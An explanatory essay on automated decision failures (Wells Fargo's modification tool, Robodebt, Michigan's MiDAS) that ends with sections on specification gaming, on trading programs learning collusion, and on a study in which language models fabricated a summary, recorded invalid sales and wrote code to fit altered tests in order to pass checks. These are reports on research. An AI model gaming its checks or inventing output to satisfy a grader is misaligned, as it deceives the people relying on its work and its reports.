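In 2020, the California court approved a settlement for 505 borrowers who had lost their homes. Soon afterwards, Wells Fargo identified another 741 who belonged in the same group. A separate case covered about 1,830 borrowers whose homes the bank had not foreclosed on, according to the *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2021). Some had still lost their homes, either by selling them for less than they owed or because another company took over the loan and foreclosed.

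The three groups total 3,076 borrowers. That is close to the roughly 3,200 accounts in the *Consent Order* (2022) that settled a wider case between Wells Fargo and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending. Compensation for these accounts came to about $77.2 million, nearly ten times the amount originally set aside. The familiar figures of 870 and 545 are therefore out of date, and the number of foreclosures more than doubled.

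Wells Fargo told CNN Money that the error was not necessarily responsible for the foreclosures, according to Engadget's *Wells Fargo says hundreds lost homes after computing 'error'* (2018). That may be true for any one borrower, since people can default again after a modification, and some of these borrowers would probably have lost their homes anyway. But lower payments would very likely have saved some of the more than a thousand households, and the CFPB's findings include "wrongful foreclosures" among the results. A researcher with the bank's data could estimate the effect by comparing these borrowers with others who only just qualified, since the two groups should otherwise be similar.

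### The error that the bank found and thought harmless

In *Compliance Failures Result in Hundreds of Accidental Foreclosures*, the Loyola University Chicago law student Richard Shepherd took the first disclosure to mean that no audit, board or regulator had noticed the error for five years. The CFPB later found that the bank had known about the overstated fees since late 2013. Staff reviewed the problem then and concluded that it did not affect anyone's chance of a modification. They tried to correct the calculation, but in March 2018 the bank discovered that the tool was still failing to offer some borrowers modifications.

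Goyda told The Atlantic in 2018 that the bank had corrected the error when it found it, but that "this particular impact wasn't something that anybody thought to look for." According to the CFPB, however, somebody had looked for it and reached the wrong conclusion. Wells Fargo settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court has decided between the two accounts.

On either account, staff misunderstood what the wrong fee could do, and nothing in the findings suggests that they knowingly let the refusals continue. Their conclusion may have seemed reasonable, since a couple of thousand dollars is small compared with a mortgage and customers were not paying it. But from late 2013 the bank knew there was a wrong number in the tool it used to decide whether people kept their homes. The obvious test was to rerun the refused applications with the correct fee and count how many decisions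 changed. The CFPB did not report whether anyone tried this.

Between March 2013 and October 2014, a similar fault also caused one of Wells Fargo's loan-decision tools to miscalculate escrow, the money a lender collects for property taxes and insurance. In 2016, the federal bank regulator found that this had affected 76,720 accounts and led to about 184 wrong refusals. By then, the bank had good reason to know that a wrong figure in such a tool could lead it to wrongly refuse people loan modifications.

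### Two refusals a week

From 15 March 2010 to 30 April 2018 is 424 weeks. On the bank's figure of 870 customers, the error therefore produced

870 / 424 ≈ 2 cases a week.

With the later figure of 3,200, it comes to between seven and eight a week.

Wells Fargo received 1.6 million HAMP applications and approved 28% of them, according to The Atlantic. Spread evenly over the same period, that is about 3,800 applications and 2,700 refusals a week. The true volume was higher, because the errors also affected other modification programmes. Even if nothing about the applicants changed, chance alone would typically move the weekly number of refusals up or down by about

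√(3,800 × 0.28 × 0.72) ≈ 28.

Nobody could pick out two or even eight extra refusals in such a series. Approving all 3,200 would have raised the approval rate only from 28% to 28.2%. Managers also had no sudden jump to investigate, because the errors began about a year into the programme and were part of nearly all the past results they might have used for comparison.

Checking decisions more closely would not have helped much either. In the escrow case, there was roughly one wrong refusal for every 417 accounts with a wrong figure. An auditor who checked only the final decisions on 100 of those accounts would have had about a 21% chance of finding a mistake, whereas recalculating the escrow would have revealed an error in the first account.

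If the tool added the maximum allowed attorneys' fee to the actual fee, the total exceeded the maximum whenever there was a fee. A check that the counted fee never exceeded the maximum would have caught the error on the first application with a fee. This check takes much less work than finding the few borrowers whose decisions changed, but it has to run inside the tool, where the fee is still visible. US bank regulators asked for this general kind of testing in their 2011 guidance on model risk.

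### Why lenders rarely learn of wrongful refusals

A lender that approves someone who won't repay finds out when the payments stop. If it refuses someone who would have repaid, it makes no loan, so the mistake never appears in its losses. A manager who judges an automated lending tool by its default rate could therefore conclude that the tool is working well even if it wrongly refuses many people.

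In credit scoring, *reject inference* means estimating how refused applicants would have repaid. The estimate usually relies on the assumption that refused applicants behave like approved ones with similar records. The lender cannot check this because it has no repayment data for the loans it refused. It can get better evidence by approving a few random applicants from just below its threshold, but some of those loans will not be repaid.

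Wells Fargo could have found its errors more easily, because whether a borrower qualified depended mostly on rules and arithmetic. The bank could have identified a wrongful refusal by recalculating the file, without waiting to see whether anyone repaid. Nothing prompted it to do so, because a refused modification leaves no repayment record. Refusals also seemed justified afterward. Borrowers who were refused a modification were more likely to end in foreclosure, which then looked like proof that the loan could not have been saved.

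The applicants could not correct this error. A borrower knows her income and roughly what she owes, but has no reason to suspect a figure that never appears on her bill. Alicia Hernandez, who brought the California case, defaulted on the mortgage for her New Jersey condominium in about 2012 or 2013. Wells Fargo refused her a trial modification and foreclosed in 2015. In 2018 she received a letter about the miscalculation and a cheque for about $15,000.

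Some borrowers did not receive a refusal at all. The CFPB found that from 2013 to 2018 the bank failed to offer about 190 people a modification that required no application, because its records wrongly listed them as dead. Any of them could have pointed out the error immediately if the bank had told them about it.

### The duty to give specific reasons

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it, a US lender that refuses a credit application must normally notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving the complete application. The lender must give the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying only that the applicant failed the lender's internal standards or scored too low is not enough. The reasons must also be the ones that actually affected the decision.

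A lender can fairly easily identify what lowered an applicant's points-based score. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income, where the average applicant gets 35, and 10 for length of credit history, where the average is 12. The applicant is 15 points below average on income and two below on credit history, so the lender reports income first. Regulation B's official commentary accepts this kind of comparison.

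A more complex model may not assign a fixed number of points to income, because the effect of income depends on everything else in the application. Lenders then use statistical methods that divide the score among the factors, but two reasonable methods can rank the factors differently. The CFPB said in a 2022 circular that the duty applies in full however complex the model is, even if the technology is too opaque for the lender to identify its reasons. In a second circular, in 2023, it warned lenders against picking the nearest reason from a standard checklist when the real reason was something else.

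The duty to give reasons remains in force in 2026 because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. The CFPB has cut back its enforcement and withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but guidance only explains how a regulator reads the law. States can also bring their own cases.

### Massachusetts and Earnest

In July 2025, the attorney general of Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company that used automated models to judge applications. The state alleged that one model used the average default rate at an applicant's college to judge them, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Until 2023, a separate rule automatically rejected certain applicants because of their immigration status. The state also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for unfair effects and had given some rejected applicants inadequate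 reasons. Earnest agreed to new testing, written policies and reports to the state. Because the case settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

Including the college default rate in the model was a choice, and the model may have calculated the rate perfectly. If the allegations are right, the problem was closer to a specification error than to the alleged mistake in Wells Fargo's formula. An accurate notice could have exposed it. An applicant who learned that former students' defaults had counted against her could have objected that she had never missed a payment herself, and a regulator who saw the same reason on many notices could have asked whom it affected.

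### Whether stated reasons would have exposed the Wells Fargo error

Regulation B probably did not protect most of the Wells Fargo borrowers. The Act's notice requirement does not cover refusals of further credit to people already in default under the same arrangement, and these borrowers generally were. But federal mortgage rules gave them a similar right. Since January 2014, those rules have required large servicers, the companies that collect payments and handle defaults, to give specific reasons for refusing a modification to a borrower who applied on time. If the refusal depends on a calculation of the modification's value to the loan's owner, the servicer must also list the inputs.

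The errors continued for more than four years after those rules took effect. Wells Fargo said in its 2018 report that an internal review had found them. The requirement to give reasons was evidently not enough to reveal the problem. This case is weak evidence about the value of notices in general, because not all the affected borrowers were entitled to one and a notice could be incomplete.

The invented borrower's notice could truthfully say that the payment would exceed 31% of her income, since that was the reason the tool refused her. To find the error, she would need to know that the bank had counted $4,500 in attorneys' fees, that the attorneys had charged $2,000, and that the limit was $2,500. An appeal to a different employee would not help if that person ran the same tool and got the same answer.

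A notice that showed the fee beside the invoice and the limit, or listed how the bank calculated the new balance, would have given her a fair chance of spotting the error. Few borrowers facing foreclosure would check such figures, but the same wrong formula affected everyone's calculation, so one successful complaint could have exposed it. That would have helped the other borrowers if the bank had then corrected the formula for them and reviewed their refusals too. The bank's own staff could also have used the breakdown to compare thousands of files.

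## How benefit systems applied false assumptions at scale

Wells Fargo's program got a legal fee wrong and then applied sensible rules to the result. In two government programs, much of the harm came from the rules themselves, which were specification errors. Australia's program treated people's average earnings as their actual earnings, and Michigan's treated conflicting or missing records as fraud. But officials in both places received warnings while the programs were running, so a failure to understand the programs can explain only some of the harm.

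### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. The Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy. The main account is the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), from the inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland.

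By law, a recipient's benefit for a fortnight depends on what they earned in that fortnight, so that help arrives when they need it. The tax office did not have fortnightly figures. It had a total from each employer, and the employer could give the period as the whole financial year. The scheme turned these totals into debts in four steps:

1. A program compared the employer's total with the earnings that the recipient had declared.
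2. If the two differed, the department wrote to the recipient and told them to explain the difference online.
3. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's total, the program divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period.
4. Wherever the average was too high for the benefit that the person had received, the program recorded an overpayment and the department demanded the money back, often with a 10% penalty.

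Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits with no earnings. She declares everything correctly. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150, the program reduces each payment by

0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = $425.

| Fortnights | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings | Correct reduction | Program's reduction |
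|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–13, in work | $2,000 | $1,000 | No benefit to reduce | No benefit to reduce |
| 14–26, on benefits | $0 | $1,000 | $0 | $425 |

Over 13 fortnights, the false debt is $5,525, or $6,077.50 with the penalty. The error is the assumption that she earned the same amount all year. The employer's total and the division are both correct.

If the employer had given the exact dates of her job, the program would have spread the $26,000 over the 13 fortnights in which she worked and found no debt. But exact dates prevent this error only for people whose pay is steady while they are employed. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed departmental data for the inquiry, wrote in The Conversation that among recipients with earnings, under 3% of those on youth payments and about 5% of those on Newstart, the main unemployment benefit, had a stable income over a financial year. Of those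 whose income varied, more than 80% had periods when it differed from their average by over $200 a fortnight. The program's assumption was therefore wrong for nearly everyone with earnings, although these figures do not show what share of the debts was false, since some people sent in payslips and others really had been overpaid.

Deanna Amato, whose court case later forced the government to concede, was in almost the same position as the invented woman. She worked full-time for the first half of a financial year and received a student benefit in the second.

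### The checks that the department removed

Human Services had compared tax and welfare records for years before Robodebt. Each year it selected about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained unexplained, required the employer to supply more detailed pay records. Officers averaged a person's income only in limited circumstances, and often with that person's agreement.

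Robodebt was to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, or about 289,000 for each year, more than 14 times as many as before. The government expected gross savings of A$1.1 billion, which it could achieve only by keeping staff out of the process. The scheme treated a discrepancy, previously a reason to investigate, as enough to establish a debt unless the recipient disproved it.

Disproving it was hard because the department asked about earnings from as long as five years earlier, while its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had also gone out of business. The department left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online, and it told officers to send anyone who got through back to the website.

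Trials in 2015 showed that only about 40% of recipients contacted the department. Many of the letters went to people who had left the benefit system years before and had since moved house. The department therefore had good reason to expect that most people would end up with an averaged debt, yet it launched the online version nationally in September 2016 without properly evaluating the trials. Some people who did reply also had their income averaged. They logged on and confirmed the employer's annual total because it was correct, and nobody had warned them that the program would then average it.

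The online system also had ordinary implementation errors, according to the Royal Commission. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it counted the same earnings twice when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. Fixing all of these errors would still have left the invented woman with a debt of $5,525.

### What Robodebt cost

Counts of the people affected range from about 400,000 to more than 500,000. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, against more than 400,000 people. The government did not collect all of that, and under a 2020 settlement it agreed to return more than A$720 million, drop about A$400 million in demands and pay A$112 million in compensation, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*. The same article reports that the inquiry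 found the scheme had caused at least three known suicides.

The government conceded quickly once a court was about to rule. Amato brought a test case in 2019, and the government admitted that the debt was unlawful. That September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that averaging did not comply with the law. In November the government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone, and in 2020 it cancelled those it had already raised.

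The Royal Commission then uncovered new evidence, which led the victims to reopen their class action. A court approved a further settlement in June 2026. The lawsuits have now cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). Ministers had expected the entire budget package that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion.

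The company that funded the class action has appealed over its share of the money, as Caulfield (2026) reported in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*. The government is preparing a law to exempt the compensation of about 125,000 people from tax and from the income tests for benefits, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

The government has done more to reform its budget process than its use of automation. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law and include any legal advice on this. It also asked the government to consider a legal framework for automated decisions, in which departments would publish their rules and algorithms for experts to examine. The commission itself published process maps, made by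 the consultancy Deloitte, that trace how tax data became debts. The government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations at least in principle, and the budget changes are in place. But in March 2026, in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation of automated decisions.

### How Michigan's program found fraud

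Michigan's unemployment agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The state had borrowed almost $4 billion from the federal government to pay benefits during the recession. Auditors had told the agency that its staff were too hesitant to accuse people of fraud, Bridge Michigan reported, and the agency had made cutting its operating costs the first priority in its request for bids. In the year MiDAS started, Governor Rick Snyder signed a budget that cut more than 500 of the agency's staff.

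The program looked for conflicts between a claimant's statements and other records, such as employers' reports. When it found one, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. It treated a missing reply as evidence of fraud. As late as March 2020, the agency could also accuse a person of fraud if they had made a mistake on a claim and chose "I needed the money" from a list of explanations.

When MiDAS showed no reply from a claimant, the claimant had often sent one that the program could not find. GovTech's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, which reprints a Detroit Free Press investigation, describes several such cases from appeal rulings. Nathan Gazza faxed his form to the agency, where it went into a filing system whose scans MiDAS could not read. The agency then accused him of fraud. Other records disappeared or were corrupted when the agency moved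 them from its 30-year-old mainframe.

Gregory Saltzman failed to register for work, which should have stopped his benefits, but the agency kept paying him for months and then accused him of fraud. The judge called the evidence close to "laughable", since failing to register doesn't improve anyone's chances of getting benefits.

MiDAS therefore had bad data as well as a bad rule. If the rule had required someone to ask for another copy of a missing form, the lost records would have done much less harm.

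The accusations were ruinous. People the agency found guilty of fraud had to repay their benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, so someone who had received $10,000 could owe $50,000 before interest. They had 30 days to appeal, but MiDAS reopened claims from as far back as 2007, and the agency sent many notices to old addresses, according to Kohl's *Automated Stategraft*. In about a year, the agency's fund of penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million.

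### What the 93% figure counts

MiDAS is best known for its 93% error rate, which applies to the fraud findings it made without human review between October 2013 and August 2015. The agency has acknowledged that about 20,000 of these findings were false, which implies a total of about 21,500. The rate does not cover ordinary benefit decisions or fraud findings in which staff took some part. Those fraud findings had a lower but still significant error rate.

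Kohl applies the 93% error rate to more than 60,000 fraud findings, which would make nearly 56,000 of them wrong. But she also writes that the agency wrongly accused 40,000 people. If that is correct, the 93% cannot apply to all the findings. The error rate would be about two-thirds, which is still very high for findings of fraud.

A fraud check can be right about most claimants and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 claimants commit fraud, and a check catches all of them but also flags 13,300 of the 99,000 honest claimants. It clears about 87% of the honest claimants, which might look respectable in a test, but 93% of the people it flags are innocent. When fraud is rare, even a fairly careful check mostly flags honest people with untidy records. The flags can help an investigator decide where to look, but an agency that sends a fraud notice to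 everyone flagged will mostly accuse innocent people.

Michigan's Court of Claims approved a $20 million settlement in *Bauserman v. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency* in January 2024. The money went to about 3,000 people, an average of roughly $6,700 each, nearly nine years after the case began. If 40,000 people were falsely accused, as is usually reported, the settlement covered about one in thirteen. The agency had also refunded nearly $21 million in 2017. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* describes claimants who had lost homes, gone bankrupt or failed credit checks.

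### Not knowing and disregarding

An operator may not know what its system does, or it may carry on despite knowing or having a warning specific enough to check. More information can fix only the first problem. The two are hard to tell apart in a large organisation because a warning can reach one office while the person who approves the system works in another.

The averaging used in Robodebt would produce wrong debts, and the law did not allow it. By late 2014, lawyers at Social Services had written that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, and the department's policy staff had written that the resulting debts might be wrong. In February 2015, Human Services passed on the legal warning in a document for ministers. By 3 March, the draft proposal for Cabinet stated that no new law was necessary. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely claimed that the way the department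 assessed income would not change.

The strongest evidence about what the scheme's designers and managers knew comes from the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). The Commission investigated six people referred by the Royal Commission, found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and cleared the other four. It concluded that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, "knew and intended" that automatic averaging would be central to the scheme, and that he deliberately told two Social Services officers it would not involve averaging.

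Withnell understood the system but may have been mistaken about the law. The commission thought it possible that two colleagues had persuaded him by late February 2015 that no legislation was necessary, and it was not satisfied that he meant to mislead the Cabinet committee.

Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, misled the Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints about government, during an inquiry in early 2017. She left the 2014 legal advice out of one response. In another, she said that the departments had since changed how they planned to use averaging. Wilson told investigators she had believed the scheme did not involve averaging, but the commission found that she knew both responses were misleading. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law. Human Services, which had paused the scheme in January, restarted it.

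The commission did not refer either of them for prosecution, because what they told its investigators is not admissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak. Its findings therefore meet a lower standard of proof than a conviction would. Even so, the findings are hard to explain by ignorance, because people do not hide facts they are unaware of. Wilson's conduct shows knowledge of the legal doubt, but not necessarily of how many debts were wrong.

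Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, signed the February document, which warned that the law would have to change. Eleven days later, the draft proposal no longer mentioned the need to change the law. The Royal Commission thought it "not credible" that anyone closely involved could have believed the plan had fundamentally changed. According to SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, the anti-corruption investigation cleared Morrison and blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to realise that the advice was misleading. In his *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026), Morrison welcomed this as clearing him of misleading Cabinet.

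The finding that he was not corrupt seems compatible with the view that he should have asked why the legal problem had gone away. Other Cabinet members had less information. If they read only the proposal, they could not have known that it involved averaging.

Officers who had once checked files by hand were well placed to see what had changed. In February 2017, a staff member named Taylor became concerned that Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, was being misled, and emailed her. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* quotes the email, which described "a very dramatic change" in how the department assessed income and calculated debts. Taylor's email suggests that some junior staff understood the scheme better than they thought their superiors did but lacked the authority to stop it. The anti-corruption investigation later cleared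 Campbell.

The warnings continued in July 2017, when the tax office asked for an assurance about how Human Services was using its data. *'Compromised' in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) reports that in September of that year, Social Services' own lawyers sought advice that would justify averaging. In 2018, a new head of Human Services raised the scheme's lawfulness with the department's chief lawyer, but the scheme ran for more than another year.

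Other officials therefore caused much of the ignorance about Robodebt. Social Services officers, Cabinet and the Ombudsman all received false or incomplete accounts from people who had better information. Better training in how the program worked would not have helped them, because the people explaining it were misleading them.

Ignorance better explains the faults that nobody seems to have chosen, such as the program counting some earnings twice. It is less clear whether ignorance explains the 10% penalty. Human Services could lawfully charge it only if a person had failed to report a change in income, and the Royal Commission found no sign that anyone had considered whether an averaged debt proved this. Those responsible may not have known that the penalty was unlawful, but only because they had not checked. It is also unclear whether ignorance explains the harm to people who could not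 use the website, which the Royal Commission attributed to "obliviousness" or, worse, "callous disregard", without deciding which.

### What Michigan's officials knew

There is less evidence about individual officials in Michigan. Agency managers could reasonably have missed the lost records when MiDAS started, but by the spring of 2014 this was becoming harder to excuse. On 29 April, a judge threw out a fraud finding against the landscaping worker Robert Kester and blamed "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system". The agency's representative had conceded at the hearing that Kester committed no fraud. In May, consultants working for the state reported that documents from the old system were often unavailable, and in September they reported that the scanning software was not fully integrated with MiDAS.

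The agency let the program keep making fraud findings by itself until August 2015, more than 15 months after Kester's ruling. Its front-line representatives evidently knew about individual errors. GovTech does not establish which managers read the rulings or the consultants' reports, and state officials would not explain what had gone wrong. But the agency had the information, and a check of a few hundred fraud findings would have revealed an error rate anywhere near 93%, so managers could have remained unaware of the problem only by not looking at the evidence.

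According to Kohl, the developer of MiDAS claimed that the program had worked as the state intended, and that officials asked to turn it off only after newspapers covered the story. The company had an interest in blaming the state. It is plausible that MiDAS followed the state's instructions, but that does not show that anyone wanted to accuse honest people.

Steve Gray, who became head of the agency in 2019, told Bridge Michigan in 2020 that the state's low recipiency rate was no accident and "was baked into the system". That rate, the share of jobless people who qualify for benefits, had fallen from 40% to 27%. Gray was describing a system that made benefits hard to get, and did not say that anyone had planned the false fraud findings. Some of the fall presumably came from laws that Snyder signed in 2011, which openly restricted who could claim. Gray's remark also needs care because he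 had campaigned against MiDAS before he ran the agency and was explaining delays for which lawmakers were criticising him.

His remark fits the state's stated priorities. Those who commissioned MiDAS wanted lower costs and more fraud findings, and in the system's first quarter the agency recovered $63 million in overpayments, twice as much as the quarter before. A manager watching that figure would have thought the program was a success. None of this shows that Snyder or his appointees knew in 2013 that most of MiDAS's accusations would be false. But they had asked for a system that was quicker to accuse people, and had removed many of the staff who might have noticed its mistakes.

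Ignorance cannot explain what the agency did later. It has apologised for the false accusations, but Kohl writes that as of 2024 it was still taking money from the wages and tax refunds of people who had missed the 30-day deadline, because it regarded their cases as final.

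## What changes when behaviour is learned from data

Robodebt averaged people's income because someone had written a rule to do so, and anyone with access to the code could have found that rule. In *machine learning*, people write the training code and choose an *objective*, a number that training should make as large or as small as possible. The computer then adjusts the numbers inside a model, sometimes billions of them, until the model does better on the objective. Engineers call this optimisation. The resulting numbers, which nobody wrote, determine how the model treats each case.

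An operator can learn from the training code how training searches for a model and what it rewards, but not what the resulting model has learned to do. AI-written source code can also be hard to understand, but a patient reader can follow it line by line.

The specification of a learned system consists of its objective, its training data and its tests. The objective defines success, the training data determine which cases the model learns from, and the tests determine which version goes live. A mistake in any of them is a specification error, even if the training code is correct.

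### A debt collector's model

Suppose a debt collector has 2,000 claims of $500 each and enough staff to pursue half of them. It wants to recover money that people owe. It trains a model to predict how much each claim will bring in within 30 days, and its staff pursue the claims with the highest predictions. The core of the training code could be two lines:

```
target = money_received(past_claims, days=30)
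model.fit(past_claims, target)
```

Half of the people have kept their records and know how to dispute a claim. The others have lost their paperwork, have moved house or cannot afford advice. In both groups, 20% of the claims are wrong, and 30% of people who owe the money pay within 30 days. When a claim is wrong, the people with records dispute it and pay nothing, but 30% of the others pay anyway.

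| If staff pursued the whole group | People able to contest | People least able to contest |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recovered money that people owed | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Recovered money that nobody owed | $0 | $30,000 |
| Average per claim | $120 | $150 |

If the model can tell the groups apart from the data, it will rank the second group higher, and that group's advantage comes entirely from money that nobody owed. The model could do this without a column for "unable to contest", by using an out-of-date address or a missing email instead. The 30-day limit would probably make the bias worse, since even a valid claim can take longer than that to settle once someone disputes it.

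This is *specification gaming*, which means scoring well on the stated objective without achieving its purpose. The search keeps whatever patterns improve the predictions. One pattern here is that some people pay debts they do not owe, and using it does not require any wish to exploit them.

Subtracting refunds from the target would achieve little, because people who cannot contest a claim seldom get a refund. The collector would instead have to check a random sample of claims itself, including those paid without complaint, and change the target to count only money that people owed.

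### Trading programs that learned to hold back

A trader who knows an asset's true value can profit by buying it when it is underpriced. But each purchase pushes the price up, so if two well-informed traders both buy heavily, neither makes much profit. They would earn more if both bought less, although either could then gain by buying more while the other did not. Human traders might solve this problem by forming a cartel, a secret agreement not to compete.

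In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market to see whether programs would reach the same result without an agreement. In the basic version, two programs trade a new asset in each period, and both know its value. A "noise trader" also places random orders. A market maker sees only the total of these orders and sets the price. Another group of investors responds to the price but ignores news about the asset's value. The two programs cannot communicate, and each one's objective is its own profit.

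The programs used Q-learning, a simple kind of *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and updates its estimates of how well they pay. Each program keeps a table with an estimate for every combination of situation and order. The situation consists of the last price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value. With 31 possible prices, 10 values and 15 orders, the table has

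31 × 10 × 10 × 15 = 46,500 entries.

After each period, the program updates one entry:

new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate in the next situation).

At first the program mostly chooses orders at random. As training continues, it increasingly chooses the order with the highest estimate. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each type of market and let each session continue until the programs' strategies had stayed the same for a million periods.

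The programs consistently earned more than traders would if they competed. In a market with little random trading and many investors who ignored news, their profits averaged about 10% above the competitive level, or about 0.75 on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the profit of a perfect cartel. Their restrained trading also made the market less liquid and its prices less accurate.

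The programs reached this result in two ways, depending on the market. In markets with little random trading and many investors who ignored news, the last price showed whether someone had traded aggressively. The programs traded cautiously while prices moved moderately, but after a large price movement both traded aggressively for about two periods, which reduced their profits. This worked as a punishment for trading aggressively, though the programs contained no concept of punishment or of a rival. When the researchers removed the last price from the table, the extra profit disappeared.

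In markets with a lot of random trading, the last price revealed little about the other program's orders. When the researchers forced one program to order more, the other did not react. Here the extra profit came from a mistake in learning. Suppose that a large order earns 10 on average and a small one earns 8, that both estimates are correct, and that we ignore future periods. If random trades cause one large order to lose 300, its estimate becomes

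0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−300) = 6.9.

The program now has a higher estimate for the small order and, once random exploration has nearly stopped, may never place the large one again. An equally unusual gain of 320 would raise the large order's estimate to 13.1, but the program would then keep placing large orders, and their ordinary results would bring the estimate back down. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck. Both programs end up trading too cautiously, and each earns more because the other does. Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

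### Whether this is collusion, and whether it happens in real markets

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires a secret agreement, which the researchers themselves say was absent. His objection is more persuasive for the second mechanism, in which neither program does anything to enforce the other's cooperation. Dou and colleagues accept that some earlier work would not call this second mechanism collusion. But investors on the other side of the trades face similar harm under either mechanism, whatever it is called.

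Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested whether trading programs that learn their behaviour punish each other for breaking ranks. They copied a running market, forced one trader to break ranks in the copy, and compared how its rival behaved in the two versions. The Q-learning programs they tested went 86% of the way from competitive to cartel behaviour, but the rival never reacted. Breaking ranks would have earned a program an extra 23% of one period's competitive profit. Programs that counted only immediate profit, and so could not be deterred by later punishment, traded even less.

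This is good evidence for the learning mistake. It is weaker evidence about the punishment mechanism, because Tran and Yu's market did not include the investors who ignore news, and Dou and colleagues found punishment only where there were many such investors.

Nobody has yet shown either mechanism at work in a live market. Goldstein (2026), one of the three researchers, told a European Central Bank forum that the data needed to study this are not readily available. The simulations needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. Firms could do this training in a simulated market before trading real money, as Dou and colleagues say hedge funds often do, but the real market might behave differently. Newer methods learn faster. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports collusive pricing within 50,000 periods, although at one price change an hour that would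 still take nearly six years.

Collusion may also be harder between different kinds of programs. In a pricing experiment in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of language models began sustained collusion after an average of 195 rounds, but no pair made up of a language model and a Q-learning program did so within 1,000 rounds. Real firms may use similar programs, however. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that trading agents with similar training data or the same underlying model may make the same mistakes.

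The simulations are therefore convincing evidence that programs can learn to stop competing without anyone telling them to, but they give no estimate of how often this happens. The paper was still under peer review in July 2025, and the *American Economic Review* had asked Dou and colleagues to revise it.

### Language models that exploit their instructions

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested language models in eight settings where an unintended action would score well. In one, the model had to complete several tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. The instructions said a program would check only whether every task had an answer in the right format. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program and then invented a summary of an article that did not exist.

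In another setting, the model had to record sales on the last day of a quarter but had too few valid ones to meet its quota. It could meet the quota by recording an invalid sale, such as one that belonged to a colleague. In two coding settings, the researchers changed one test to expect a wrong answer, so any model whose code passed every test had gamed the specification.

Every leading model tested did this at least some of the time in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 did it most, and the two Claude models did it least. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is weak evidence about the models operators can choose in late 2026.

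The effect of training is likely to stay relevant for longer. The researchers compared four pairs of openly available models from before and after reinforcement learning that improved their step-by-step reasoning. Specification gaming rose in every pair, by 32% to 170% relative to the earlier rate. The average rise was 43% in the non-coding settings and 301% in the coding ones.

Part of the rise may reflect greater ability, since some earlier models could not get far enough in the harder tasks to exploit them. The researchers could not see how the leading companies train their models, so they could not tell whether training had rewarded similar exploits or encouraged a general style of reasoning that leads to them. They cite Anthropic's statement in February 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 sometimes wrote code to fit particular tests, at least partly because its training had rewarded this.

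Other evidence from 2025 suggests that the problem also occurs outside these eight settings. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite a study by Bondarenko and colleagues that found specification gaming in a chess task. They also cite METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which reported incidents in realistic programming work.

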